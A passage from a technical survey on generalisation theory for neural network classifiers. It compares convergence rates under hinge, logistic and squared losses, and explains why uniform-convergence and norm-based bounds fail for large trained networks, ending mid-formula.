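Taking $k$ of order $n^{1/(3d)}$ keeps the bracket positive, but then the bound is only of order $n^{-2(1+q)/(3(2+q))}$. The construction also uses a separate patch for each cell, so the number of patches grows with $n$, and the constant in the upper bound depends on that number. The table gives the orders for a million examples, without constants or logarithms.

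| Noise exponent $q$ | Stated rate | Rate with quadratic approximation error | Corrected lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 0.01 | 0.0022 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.00063 |
| $\infty$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

Other results also suggest this. *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Ko and Huo, 2024) cites a 1993 result with the rate $n^{-1/4}$ for $\eta$ in the Barron space, which is the corrected upper bound at $q=0$. If we treat the labels as noisy values of $\eta$, the minimax regression rate for Barron functions suggests slightly faster convergence. A plug-in classifier satisfies the same comparison inequality with squared error in place of logistic risk, so in input dimension ten with $q=0$ the rate would be $n^{-0.27}$.

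The constants also matter. When $\eta$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the variance constant $8e^M$ is 648. Multiplied by $W/n=0.01$, it gives 6.5, which exceeds the logistic risk of 0.69 for a network that always outputs zero. Comparing $f$ directly with $f^*$ instead of $\tilde f$ reduces the constant to $8e^{M/2}=72$ and needs no midpoint argument. With this constant and 1,000 weights, the product is 0.07.

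### Hinge loss and smooth η

Kim, Ohn and Kim (2018), in *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, analyse networks that minimise the hinge loss, under separate assumptions on $\eta$, on the decision boundary, or on how the inputs lie around it. Suppose $\eta$ has Hölder smoothness $\beta$. We can derive their rate from an inequality that Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, prove for any loss that changes at most in proportion to the score. For the hinge loss and scores in $[-1,1]$, a special case is that the expected hinge excess risk of the ERM is at most

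$$3\gamma+\frac{32\log N}n+8\Big(\frac{4\Gamma\log N}n\Big)^{\frac{q+1}{q+2}}+2\inf_f\mathcal E_{\text{hinge}}(f).$$

Here $N$ is the sup-norm covering number at radius $\gamma$ (at least 3), and $\Gamma$ is the constant in Steinwart and Scovel's variance bound for the hinge loss. The exponent $(q+1)/(q+2)$ comes from solving the usual fixed-point inequality.

Bounding the last term requires a network close to the best hinge score, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and jumps at the boundary. If a network approximates $2\eta-1$ with error at most $e$ everywhere, then dividing its output by $e$ and clipping the result to $[-1,1]$ gives exactly the best score wherever $|2\eta-1|\ge2e$. Elsewhere the excess hinge loss is at most $2|2\eta-1|\le4e$, and such inputs have probability at most $C(2e)^q$, so the approximation error is at most of order $e^{1+q}$.

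With $W$ weights, a deep network reaches $e$ of order $W^{-\beta/d}$ up to logarithms. Since $\log N$ is of order $W$, also up to logarithms, we balance

$$W^{-\beta(1+q)/d}=\Big(\frac Wn\Big)^{\frac{q+1}{q+2}},\qquad\text{which gives the rate}\qquad n^{-\frac{\beta(1+q)}{\beta(2+q)+d}}.$$

This is Kim and colleagues' rate for smooth $\eta$, as restated in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers* (Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou, 2025).

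The plug-in rate of Audibert and Tsybakov has the smaller denominator $2\beta+d$ and is faster for $q>0$. It assumes that the inputs have a density bounded from below, and the hinge result does not. Without that assumption, no method can do better, as a version of the bump argument shows. Put bumps of height $r^\beta$ on cubes of side $r$, and give each cube only so much probability that the learner can't find the sign of its bump, which is about $r^{-2\beta}/n$. The noise condition limits the total probability of the cubes to about $r^{\beta q}$. There are $r^{-d}$ cubes, so

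$$r^{-d-2\beta}/n=r^{\beta q},$$

and the excess risk $r^{\beta(1+q)}$ is the hinge rate again. With a density bounded from below, each cube would have probability of order $r^d$, and such thinly populated cubes could not exist.

For $d=10$ inputs, $\beta=2$ and $q=1$, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$. At a million examples this is about 0.03, and the network has about 5,600 weights. The exponent tends to zero as $d$ grows.

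Zhang, Shi and Zhou avoid this dependence by assuming that $\eta$ is a composition of functions in which every component either has smoothness $\beta$ and uses only $d_*$ of its inputs, or takes the maximum of some of them. For $\beta\ge1$ the exponent is the one above with $d_*$ in place of $d$. If each step combines four numbers, the example gives $n^{-0.4}$, or 0.004 at a million examples, whether the input has ten coordinates or ten thousand. For $\beta<1$ each composition reduces the smoothness, so three composed functions with $\beta=1/2$ give the same exponent as a single function with smoothness 1/8. They also prove a matching lower bound, so hinge-loss networks are optimal here up to logarithmic factors.

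An earlier analysis of convolutional networks shows what is lost without localisation. Its model satisfies the compositional assumption with $d_*=4$, but it obtained a 0-1 excess-risk rate no better than $n^{-1/8}$. For $\beta=2$, the best possible rate without a noise condition is $n^{-1/4}$. At a million examples, $n^{-1/8}$ is about 0.18 and $n^{-1/4}$ is about 0.03. The earlier analysis used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the largest deviation over the whole class, so its logistic excess-risk rate could not be faster than $n^{-1/2}$, whatever the smoothness.

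### A smooth boundary instead of a smooth η

If only the decision boundary is smooth, Kim and colleagues obtain for the hinge loss, according to the comparison by Ko and colleagues, the rate

$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+q)}{\beta(2+q)+(d-1)(1+q)}}.$$

With $\rho=(d-1)/\beta$, the exponent of the network rate is $(1+q)/(2+q+\rho(1+q))$. The Mammen–Tsybakov exponent has $\rho q$ in place of $\rho(1+q)$, so the network rate is slower. For $d=2$, $\beta=2$ and $q=1$, the network rate is $n^{-1/2}$ and the Mammen–Tsybakov rate is $n^{-4/7}$.

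The loss in the slower rate comes from the entropy of the approximating network. To guarantee an excess risk of $\delta$, the proof uses a network that disagrees with the Bayes classifier $h^*$ with probability at most $\delta$. This takes about $\delta^{-\rho}$ weights, and the bound includes the entropy of all of them. Chaining gives a smaller entropy term because, under the noise condition, a classifier with excess risk $\delta$ may disagree with $h^*$ with the larger probability $\delta^{q/(q+1)}$, and for $\rho<1$ the entropy at that coarser scale dominates the chaining bound.

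Earlier network classifiers converged more slowly than the minimax rate in this setting. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Deep Neural Network Classifiers Under Smooth Decision Boundary*, construct network classifiers that attain it, so the gap was not due to a limit on what networks can represent.

### Logistic loss when some labels are certain

Ko and colleagues assumed that $\eta$ stays away from 0 and 1. For clean images of cats and dogs, $\eta$ more plausibly equals 0 or 1 on part of the input space, because nearly every picture has one correct label. The log-odds are infinite there, so no network can approximate them uniformly. Clipping the scores at a level $M$ that grows with $n$ doesn't make the earlier proof work, since its variance constant grows like $e^M$.

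Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2023), in *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, remove the assumption. Their main idea is to compare the loss of the network with a specially constructed function of the example $(x,y)$, instead of with the loss of the unbounded $f^*$. They choose this function so that the variance condition holds with exponent 1 and a manageable constant. For $\eta$ with Hölder smoothness $\beta$, the logistic excess risk is then at most of order

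$$\Big(\frac{(\log n)^5}n\Big)^{\frac\beta{\beta+d}},$$

which is optimal up to the logarithm.

Logistic excess risk is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities. When the true probability $\eta$ is well away from 0 and 1, an error of $e$ in the prediction adds order $e^2$ to the risk, but where $\eta$ is zero, predicting $e$ adds about $e$. Setting $e=W^{-\beta/d}$ and balancing this linear approximation error against the estimation error $W/n$ gives the rate $n^{-\beta/(\beta+d)}$, with the same exponent. Ko and colleagues' approximation error is also linear, which is natural for distributions where $\eta$ reaches zero, but they exclude those distributions.

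The comparison inequality turns this logistic rate into a 0-1 rate of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+2d)}$. For $\beta=2$ and ten inputs, that is $n^{-0.083}$, while the hinge loss gives $n^{-0.14}$ without any noise condition. At a million examples, these equal 0.32 and 0.14. A noise condition improves the comparison inequality, but Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2025) note that it generally doesn't improve the logistic rate itself. They conclude that the hinge loss has a theoretical advantage and that logistic training may be suboptimal for the 0-1 loss.

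The slow 0-1 rate for logistic training is an upper bound, so the actual rate may be faster. The bound combines the worst case for the logistic risk, which involves inputs with $\eta$ near 0 or 1, with the worst case for the comparison inequality, which involves inputs with $\eta$ near 1/2. A single distribution need not be bad in both ways. Logistic training also estimates the probabilities themselves, which hinge-loss training does not.

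### Faster than 1/n

All the rates so far are slower than $1/n$. Tepakbong and colleagues prove faster ones for networks that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on the weights. They assume a hard margin $\delta$, that is, Massart's condition $|2\eta-1|>\delta$.

Suppose that the network estimates $2\eta-1$ by $f$. Under a hard margin, $f$ can contradict the Bayes classifier only where its error is at least $\delta$, so the excess risk is at most $E(f-(2\eta-1))^2/\delta^2$. This bound alone gives a rate no faster than that of the squared error. A faster rate requires showing that the trained network rarely makes errors as large as $\delta$, and the probability of such errors can be exponentially small.

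The proof works in the space of weights. Outside the set of minimisers of the penalised true risk, the risk must rise. Tepakbong and colleagues use a theorem on functions built from analytic pieces to show that at a small distance $t$ from the set, the risk has risen by at least $Kt^r$ for some $K>0$ and $r>1$. They call $r$ the separation exponent. If the empirical risk is close enough to the true risk everywhere, the trained weights lie within a small distance $\nu$ of a minimiser. The probability that this fails is at most a covering number times

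$$\exp\Big(-\frac{nK^2\nu^{2r}}{288\,\Lambda^{2r}}\Big),$$

where $\Lambda$ bounds how fast the score changes with the weights.

Under the hard margin, the excess risk then falls like $n^{-a}$, where $a$ grows without limit as the smoothness of $\eta$ increases. Under a Tsybakov condition with finite $q$, the exponent approaches $1/r$, which is less than 1. If $\eta$ comes from a teacher network that the trained network can reproduce exactly, there is no approximation error and the rate is exponential in $n$. Ordinary smoothness of $\eta$ is enough for tanh and sigmoid units, but for ReLU units the theorem requires a type of smoothness adapted to the input distribution.

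These theorems hold only above some sample size, which may be enormous. With $K=1$, $r=2$, $\nu=0.1$ and $\Lambda=1{,}000$, the exponent reaches $-1$ only at about $3\times10^{18}$ examples. The constants $K$ and $r$ also depend on the architecture, and the general argument does not guarantee that they stay stable as the network grows. Finally, if $\eta$ is continuous, the super-fast rates apply only when an empty region separates the classes.

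### The rates side by side

Each exponent below is the power of $1/n$ in the bound on 0-1 excess risk over Bayes, up to logarithmic factors. The last column uses $\beta=2$, $d=10$ and, where the rate depends on $q$, $q=1$.

| Work | Loss | Assumption besides the noise condition | Exponent | Role of the dimension | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | logistic | $\eta$ in the Barron approximation space, away from 0 and 1 | $\frac{1+q}{3(2+q)}$ | constants only | 0.22 |
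| The same, with quadratic approximation error | logistic | the same | $\frac{1+q}{2(2+q)}$ | constants only | 0.33 |
| Kim and colleagues | hinge | $\eta$ has smoothness $\beta$ | $\frac{\beta(1+q)}{\beta(2+q)+d}$ | exponent tends to 0 | 0.25 |
| Kim and colleagues | hinge | boundary has smoothness $\beta$ | $\frac{\beta(1+q)}{\beta(2+q)+(d-1)(1+q)}$ | exponent tends to 0 | 0.17 |
| Zhang, Shi and Zhou, 2025 | hinge | $\eta$ is a composition, $\beta\ge1$ | $\frac{\beta(1+q)}{\beta(2+q)+d_*}$ | only $d_*$ matters | 0.40 for $d_*=4$ |
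| Zhang, Shi and Zhou, 2023 | logistic | $\eta$ has smoothness $\beta$; no noise condition | $\frac{\beta}{2\beta+2d}$ | exponent tends to 0 | 0.08 |
| Tepakbong and colleagues | squared | hard margin, very smooth $\eta$ | any, with enough smoothness | no limit on the exponent for any $d$ | – |

The rows describe different sets of distributions, so a larger exponent doesn't mean a better method. A dimension-free exponent requires a strong assumption on $\eta$. Requiring $\eta$ to be within $m^{-1/2}$ of a network with $m$ units at every input point is a severe restriction in a thousand dimensions, though it looks mild.

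### What the theorems take for granted

In the results that balance approximation against estimation, the sample size determines the size of the network. With a million examples, Ko and colleagues' balance gives about 10,000 weights, and its corrected version gives about 1,000. If a network had as many weights as there are examples, the term $W/n$ would be of order 1 and the bound would be vacuous. The best size also depends on the smoothness of $\eta$ and, for the hinge loss, on $q$, which are unknown in advance. Some of the theorems also limit the number of nonzero weights without specifying their positions, so finding the minimiser includes searching over all their possible positions.

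The theorems in every row assume that the estimator exactly minimises its training objective, which is not convex for a network. If training stops slightly above the minimum, the bound on the surrogate excess risk grows only by a term of the same order as the gap. For the logistic loss without a noise condition, however, the comparison inequality takes a square root, so a logistic gap of 0.01 already allows a 0-1 excess risk of 0.14. None of these theorems shows that gradient descent gets that close to the minimum for such small networks, and rates for the networks that gradient descent does find require a different kind of argument. Whether trained networks satisfy the other assumptions, such as independent examples and clipped scores, is an empirical question.

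## Where the assumptions fail for large trained networks

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 18 layers and about 11 million weights. It is often trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The network is small by current standards, but it already violates some premises of the excess-risk theorems.

### The premises one by one

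The training and test images of CIFAR-10 come from one collection, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent draws from the same distribution $P$. This is no longer reasonable for photographs from another source. Training usually also crops each image at random, and crops of the same image depend on each other. The theorems still apply to the loss averaged over all crops of an image, because this average is a function of that one image.

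The theorems also require a class chosen without looking at the data. The architecture is fixed before training starts, but researchers designed and tuned such networks on the same public images. If we can list the candidate architectures, we can correct for this with a union bound, which adds at most 0.012 to a deviation bound for a million candidates and 50,000 examples.

No finite sample can confirm a noise exponent, but a large one is plausible here. Most photographs clearly show one object, so the most likely label is usually far ahead of the next. (With ten classes, this lead replaces $|2\eta-1|$.)

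The assumption of bounded outputs is more of a problem. The 0-1 loss is bounded for any network, but the logistic loss is not. Once every training example has a score of the right sign, scaling up the last layer lowers the logistic loss, so training keeps making the scores larger in magnitude. We can clip the scores to $[-10,10]$ afterwards without changing any prediction, but then $M=20$ and the variance constant $8e^M$ in the logistic-loss theorem is about $4\times10^9$. Even the improved constant $8e^{M/2}$ is about 176,000, more than three times the number of images.

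A network that classifies every training image correctly is an exact empirical risk minimiser for the 0-1 loss, because empirical risk cannot be negative. (The logistic loss has no minimiser in this case.) But we learn little about a network's true risk from knowing that it is a minimiser if the class contains many networks that fit the sample perfectly, some of which generalise very badly.

The assumption that the class is small relative to the sample clearly fails. The ratio $W/n$ of weights to images is 220, and the risk can never exceed 1, so a bound of order $W/n$ is uninformative. Reducing $W/n$ to 0.1 would take 110 million images, before constants and logarithms. The bound on the VC dimension, of order $WL\log W$, is about 3 billion. For 50,000 examples, balancing approximation and estimation error as Ko and colleagues do would give a network with about 1,400 weights, and the corrected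 version of their balance would give about 220.

### Networks fit random labels

A vacuous bound could just be loose, if the networks that training can reach vary much less than the weight count suggests. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and retraining standard networks with the same settings. Random labels have no relation to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

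| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% |

These runs used no weight decay and no random cropping. After training on random labels, every network had a test accuracy of about 10%, no better than guessing. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

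With weight decay, Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted random labels on CIFAR-10, although AlexNet failed to converge. On the true labels, Inception reached 85.75% test accuracy without weight decay or random cropping, against 89.05% with both.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can produce any outputs on $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. We project the inputs onto a line, sort them, and let one hidden unit switch on just before each input. Only the first unit is active at the first input, only the first two at the second, and so on, so we can choose the output weights one at a time to match each target. For CIFAR-10, $n=50{,}000$ and $d=3{,}072$, so 103,072 weights are enough.

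Suppose that a bound on the generalisation gap holds for every distribution and depends only on the architecture, the sample size and the confidence level. Then it must also hold for random labels, where Inception's gap in the experiment was 0.90. It has the same value on the true labels, where the gap was only 0.14, so the bound must be loose there. The argument extends to bounds that use the images or the training algorithm but ignore the labels, such as those based on uniform stability, which measures how much the loss can change, in the worst case, when we replace one training example.

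The random-label experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, because these can take different values on true and random labels. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, object on these grounds to the broader claim that conventional learning theory is useless for deep networks. They note that the experiment concerns a fixed class of functions, while nonparametric statistics has long used complexity measures that depend on the distribution. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the remaining puzzle as an algorithm that generalises well despite having no simple model class.

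### Why localisation does not help

Localisation improved the earlier bounds by ignoring classifiers with large excess risk. This does not help with a rich class, because some networks that fit noise are close to the Bayes classifier $h^*$, as a variant of the construction on a line shows.

Any network can be modified to fit the sample perfectly with almost no change in its risk, provided that the projection $t$ of the input onto some fixed direction has a continuous distribution. Near each training input's value of $t$, we add to the score a thin triangular bump, just high enough to give the training example its label. Each bump takes three ReLU units with three numbers each. Together with the projection, the bumps need $9n+d+1$ weights, which is about 453,000 for CIFAR-10, or 4% of 11 million weights. Because $t$ has a continuous distribution, we can make the bumps so thin that a new input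 has a negligible probability of landing on any of them.

Now start from a network with excess risk $\delta$. After we add the bumps, its loss difference $g_h=\ell_h-\ell_{h^*}$ still has mean close to $\delta$, while its sample average is $0-R_n(h^*)$. Hence

$$(P-P_n)g_h\approx\delta+R_n(h^*)\ge\delta.$$

The expected supremum $\varphi(\delta)$ over classifiers with excess risk at most $\delta$ is therefore at least about $\delta$. But at the critical radius, the fluctuation bound $U(\delta)$, which includes $\varphi(\delta)$, must be at most $\delta/2$. No $\delta$ up to the largest excess risk in the class satisfies this, so the localised bound is vacuous. Neither a better noise exponent nor clean labels would help, since the exponent reduces only the variance term of $U$ and the inequality holds even when $R_n(h^*)=0$.

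This calculation covers fully connected networks with enough weights and no limit on how large those weights can be. A useful bound has to exclude most of the bumpy networks, and the natural way to do this is to consider only networks that training would return.

### Norms that grow with the sample

Limiting the weights does exclude thin bumps, because they need steep slopes, but this helps only if trained networks have small norms. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured these norms for fully connected networks of depth five and width 1,024 trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained each network until the score of the correct class exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99% of the training images.

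The test error fell like $n^{-0.43}$. The product of the layers' spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to $n$, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least like $n^{0.4}$. Two published bounds containing these quantities grew at least like $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data therefore reduces the test error by a factor of 2.7 and raises the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The networks processed one example per gradient step, and the bounds scaled better with $n$ for larger batches.

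### Uniform convergence over trained networks only

One could blame the norms and look for a better description of the trained networks. Nagarajan and Kolter rule this out for a family of problems by taking the smallest class that could work, the set of classifiers that the algorithm itself returns on typical samples. A smaller class would leave out some of the classifiers that we want a guarantee for. Their argument has five steps:

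1. A uniform bound with confidence $1-\delta$ must hold on some set $\mathcal S$ of samples with probability at least $1-\delta$. The class consists of the classifiers $h_S$ that the algorithm learns from samples $S$ in $\mathcal S$.
2. Suppose that we can transform each sample $S$ into a twin $S'$ that has the same distribution as $S$.
3. Suppose also that $h_S$ typically has risk below $\varepsilon$ but misclassifies every example in $S'$.
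4. Both $S$ and $S'$ lie in $\mathcal S$ with probability at least $1-2\delta$, so if $\delta$ is small, $\mathcal S$ contains such a pair.
5. The bound must cover $h_S$ on the sample $S'$, where the empirical risk is 1 and the true risk is below $\varepsilon$. The bound is therefore at least $1-\varepsilon$.

Their linear example satisfies these conditions. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A few input coordinates carry the signal $x_1=2yu$, where the fixed vector $u$ has squared length $1/n$. The other $D$ coordinates form a noise vector $x_2$, whose entries are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $32/D$, so its squared length is about 32. The algorithm starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 to increase the sum of $y$ times the score over the $n$ training examples. The learned weights are $2nu$ on the signal and $\sum_iy_ix_{2,i}$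 on the noise.

On a new example, the signal contributes exactly 4 to $y$ times the score, and the noise contributes a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation of about $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D=1{,}000n$, the standard deviation is about 1 and the test error is about 0.00004. On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise vector, which adds about 32, so $y$ times the score is about 36. If we reverse the sign of the example's noise, $y$ times the score becomes about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets the example wrong. Normal noise is symmetric, so reversing it in every training example gives an equally likely sample, and the same classifier misclassifies every example in it.

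Nagarajan and Kolter find the same behaviour in a ReLU network trained in an ordinary way. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates, and the two classes are uniform on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1. The network has one hidden layer of 100,000 units and is trained on $n$ examples, with $n$ ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. The test error falls like $n^{-1/2}$. To build the twin, they move each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switch its label. The trained network misclassifies the whole twin, even with 60,000 points, although it was not trained to do so. Plots show that the boundary bends around individual training points and is otherwise accurate enough.

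This is consistent with the classical theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. Learnability in that theorem means success on every distribution, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, whereas here one algorithm succeeds on one distribution.

### The missing direction

In the fifth step, a good classifier looks bad on an unlucky sample. Bartlett and Long object that a guarantee of low risk only has to rule out the opposite event, in which a bad classifier looks good.

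In the linear example, the one-sided bound is trivial. Every classifier in the reduced class has risk below $\varepsilon$, so its risk exceeds its training error by less than $\varepsilon$. This is circular, since we could restrict the class in this way only by knowing that the algorithm returns classifiers with low risk. Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result covers only two-sided bounds, and that they know of no easy way to make the existing tools purely one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

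### Noisy labels

When a network fits noisy labels exactly, one-sided bounds fail too. Suppose the labels are real numbers and we measure the network's squared error on fresh labels at the training inputs. At each training input, its prediction is off by the noise in the training label, so its expected excess risk equals the noise variance. Bartlett and colleagues observe that the standard norm-based bounds use no property of the input distribution and therefore also hold in this setting. These bounds can never fall below the noise variance, no matter how large the sample is or how well the network predicts at new inputs.

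Bartlett and Long prove a stronger result for linear regression with more coordinates than examples. The least-norm interpolant is the shortest weight vector that fits all the labels exactly. Their result covers any bound on its excess risk that depends only on the fitted function, the sample size and the confidence level, holds for all distributions with suitably light tails, and grows by at most a constant factor when the sample size at most doubles. For every such bound there are distributions with normal inputs on which the interpolant's excess risk is at most of order $n^{-1/2}$ with high probability, but for most sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant with probability at least 1/2.

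The proof compares a normal distribution with $Q$, the uniform distribution on a finite set of inputs drawn from it. Both produce the same fitted functions. If we sample from $Q$ as many times as there are inputs in the set, we draw about 37% of them exactly once. The interpolant repeats a single noisy label at those inputs, so its excess risk under $Q$ is at least about 0.37 times the noise variance.

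The interpolant depends only on the distinct inputs in the sample and the average label at each. We can therefore imitate $Q$ with a distribution whose inputs are normal and never repeat, and whose labels are averages of a random number of noisy draws. The fitted functions have the same distribution in both cases, so the bound does too. The bound has to be large under $Q$, so it is also large under the imitation, even though the interpolant predicts well there. Removing repeated inputs changes the sample size, so the theorem limits how quickly the bound may grow. The theorem need not apply to a bound that also uses properties of the input distribution.

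### A nearby predictor

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence can fail for the learned predictor $\hat h$ and apply it to a different one. They choose a surrogate $Q$, a predictor close to $\hat h$ that may itself be random, and split the expected generalisation gap:

$$E[R(\hat h)-R_n(\hat h)]=E[R(\hat h)-R(Q)]+E[R(Q)-R_n(Q)]+E[R_n(Q)-R_n(\hat h)].$$

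Uniform convergence has to control only the middle term. For the outer terms we need a direct comparison between $\hat h$ and $Q$.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, we can take $Q$ to be the learned classifier with its noise weights set to zero. $Q$ makes no errors, so the last two terms vanish, and the first is the test error of 0.00004 from the normal calculation. Uniform convergence over the few signal weights is easy to prove, and the only difficulty is showing that the noise weights add little error.

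Negrea and colleagues analyse the least-norm interpolant through the interpolant of the same inputs with the noise removed from the labels. They recover a risk bound that tends to the noise variance, the lowest possible value, under conditions on the input distribution introduced in earlier work on interpolation. (They first claimed this under slightly weaker conditions, but corrected it after Alexander Tsigler found an error.) They also show that any class containing the original interpolant with probability above 2/3 has a uniform bound of at least 1.5 times the noise variance.

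In another example, the inputs are strings of $2d$ random bits, and the label depends on whether more than half of them are ones. The learned classifier is right everywhere except at the strings we get by flipping every bit of a training input. Its risk is at most $n2^{-2d}$, which is negligible, but on the flipped training sample it is always wrong. The surrogate forgets the first $k$ bits of every training input and averages the classifier over random replacements. This leaves the expected risk unchanged, while the error on the flipped sample falls to about $2^{-k}$. The resulting bound on the expected gap is

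$$(n-1)2^{-2d}+2\sqrt{\log2}\,\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{(2d-k)n+1}\;2^{-k}.$$

With 100 bits, 50,000 examples and $k=30$, it equals 0.00065.

In both examples, the formula for the learned predictor is known and suggests what to remove. No such formula is known for ResNet-18. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that its predictions also split into a simple part, which determines how most inputs are classified, and fluctuations specific to the sample. Bartlett and colleagues make a similar conjecture.

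### Do the measures at least rank networks correctly?

A bound that is far too large could still be useful if it were larger for networks that generalise worse. Zhang and colleagues found a counterexample for bounds that grow with the norm of the solution. They fitted MNIST with a minimum-norm kernel method, first on the raw images and then after a wavelet transform. The norm rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

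Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison of complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, stopping each network when its loss reached the same threshold. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, weight decay, width and optimiser. For each of 40 measures, they then computed how well its ranking of the networks agreed with their ranking by generalisation gap.

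An overall rank correlation can be misleading. In this experiment, a measure that reflected only a network's depth and was otherwise random would have a correlation of 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also changed one setting at a time and averaged the correlations, which lowers that measure's score to 0.11. Many norm-based measures even had the wrong sign. The bound based on the product of spectral norms had a strong negative correlation with the generalisation gap, so networks with larger bounds tended to generalise better. Measures of sharpness, which record how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly, did best overall.

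A measure that predicts well on average can still fail completely in particular settings. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite et al., 2020) examined the worst cases for 24 of these measures in 1,600,000 ranking evaluations. Every measure had at least one experimental environment in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change. No measure was robust on both datasets, although some were quite robust in 90% of the environments on SVHN alone.

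Part of this failure is unavoidable. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), by Gastpar and colleagues, proves that in the overparameterised setting, no bound computed from the training set and the learned classifier can be tight for every distribution and every algorithm.

The coin-toss example from the first section, with a million equally likely points and a sample of 10,000, shows why. One algorithm returns the true labelling and has risk zero. Another returns a random labelling that agrees with the sample and has a risk of about 0.495. Both classifiers match the sample and look like coin tosses elsewhere, so a bound computed only from the sample and the classifier has the same distribution for both algorithms. The bound must usually be at least about 0.495 to be valid for the second algorithm, which makes it far too large for the first.

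Bounds may also take the algorithm into account. Gastpar and colleagues show that if an algorithm is accurate on certain collections of distributions, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions. Their theorems do not rule out bounds that are tight on the distributions that occur in practice, but such bounds need assumptions about those distributions.

More recent experiments have not found a measure that avoids these problems. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With one optimiser, the path norm was about $10^5$ for small samples and fell steadily as the sample grew. With another optimiser at the same learning rate, it was about $10^{-1}$ and did not consistently rise or fall with sample size. Reducing the second optimiser's learning rate tenfold raised the norm to between $10^5$ and $10^6$. The test error barely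 changed throughout.

The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training example. Zhang and Louis suggest that the optimiser keeps scaling up the scores in that phase. They also prove that for networks whose predictions do not depend on the scale of the weights, two training schedules can produce the same predictor at every step while the weights grow to very different sizes. Any measure that depends on weight size then gives different values for identical predictors.

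A weight-based PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to the training settings, but it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the much harder CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis got better results from a bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. The bound was below 1, ranked the three datasets correctly and fell with the test error as the sample grew. It does not depend on the optimiser, so it cannot show how the training method affects generalisation.

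## Bounds restricted to the networks that training finds

No condition on risk alone excludes networks that fit the training labels with thin bumps. We can instead restrict the class by properties of the networks that training returns, such as zero training error, small weights, weights close to their starting values, or a flat loss surface around the solution. A guarantee then needs a bound that holds for every network in the restricted class, and a reason to believe that training ends in that class. Several of the results below give only the bound.

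A held-out test set gives a bound on risk that doesn't depend on the network's size or how it was trained. The number of errors a fixed classifier makes on fresh examples has a binomial distribution, so if it makes 340 errors on 10,000 of them, its risk is at most about 0.037 with 95% confidence. This is a demanding standard for theoretical bounds to meet.

### Low-norm predictors with zero training error

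The theory is most complete for linear regression. Let $Y=w^*\cdot x+\xi$, where the inputs $x$ are normal with mean zero and the noise $\xi$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of $x$. No predictor has a squared-error risk below $\sigma^2$. An interpolator is a weight vector that fits every training label exactly, noise included.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples with noise variance $\sigma^2=0.25$, and only the first coordinate matters, with variance 1 and true weight 1. A million irrelevant coordinates have variance 0.0001 each. The interpolator of smallest Euclidean norm has a weight of about 0.99 on the first coordinate, and its weights on the others form a vector $v$ of squared length about 25. On the training set, $v$ reproduces the noise. On a new input, it adds only $0.0001\times25=0.0025$ to the risk, which is therefore about 0.253. The irrelevant coordinates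 shrink the first coordinate's weight just as an explicit penalty would, which Bartlett and colleagues call self-induced regularisation.

Any two-sided bound that holds for all weight vectors of this length must be at least 0.75, by a sign reversal like the one in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example. Replacing $v$ by $-v$ leaves the length and the risk unchanged but doubles every training residual, which raises the training error to 1.

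Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, consider only the vectors that have length at most $B$ and also fit the sample exactly. They prove that, with high probability, all of these satisfy

$$R(w)\le(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\,E\|x\|^2}{n},$$

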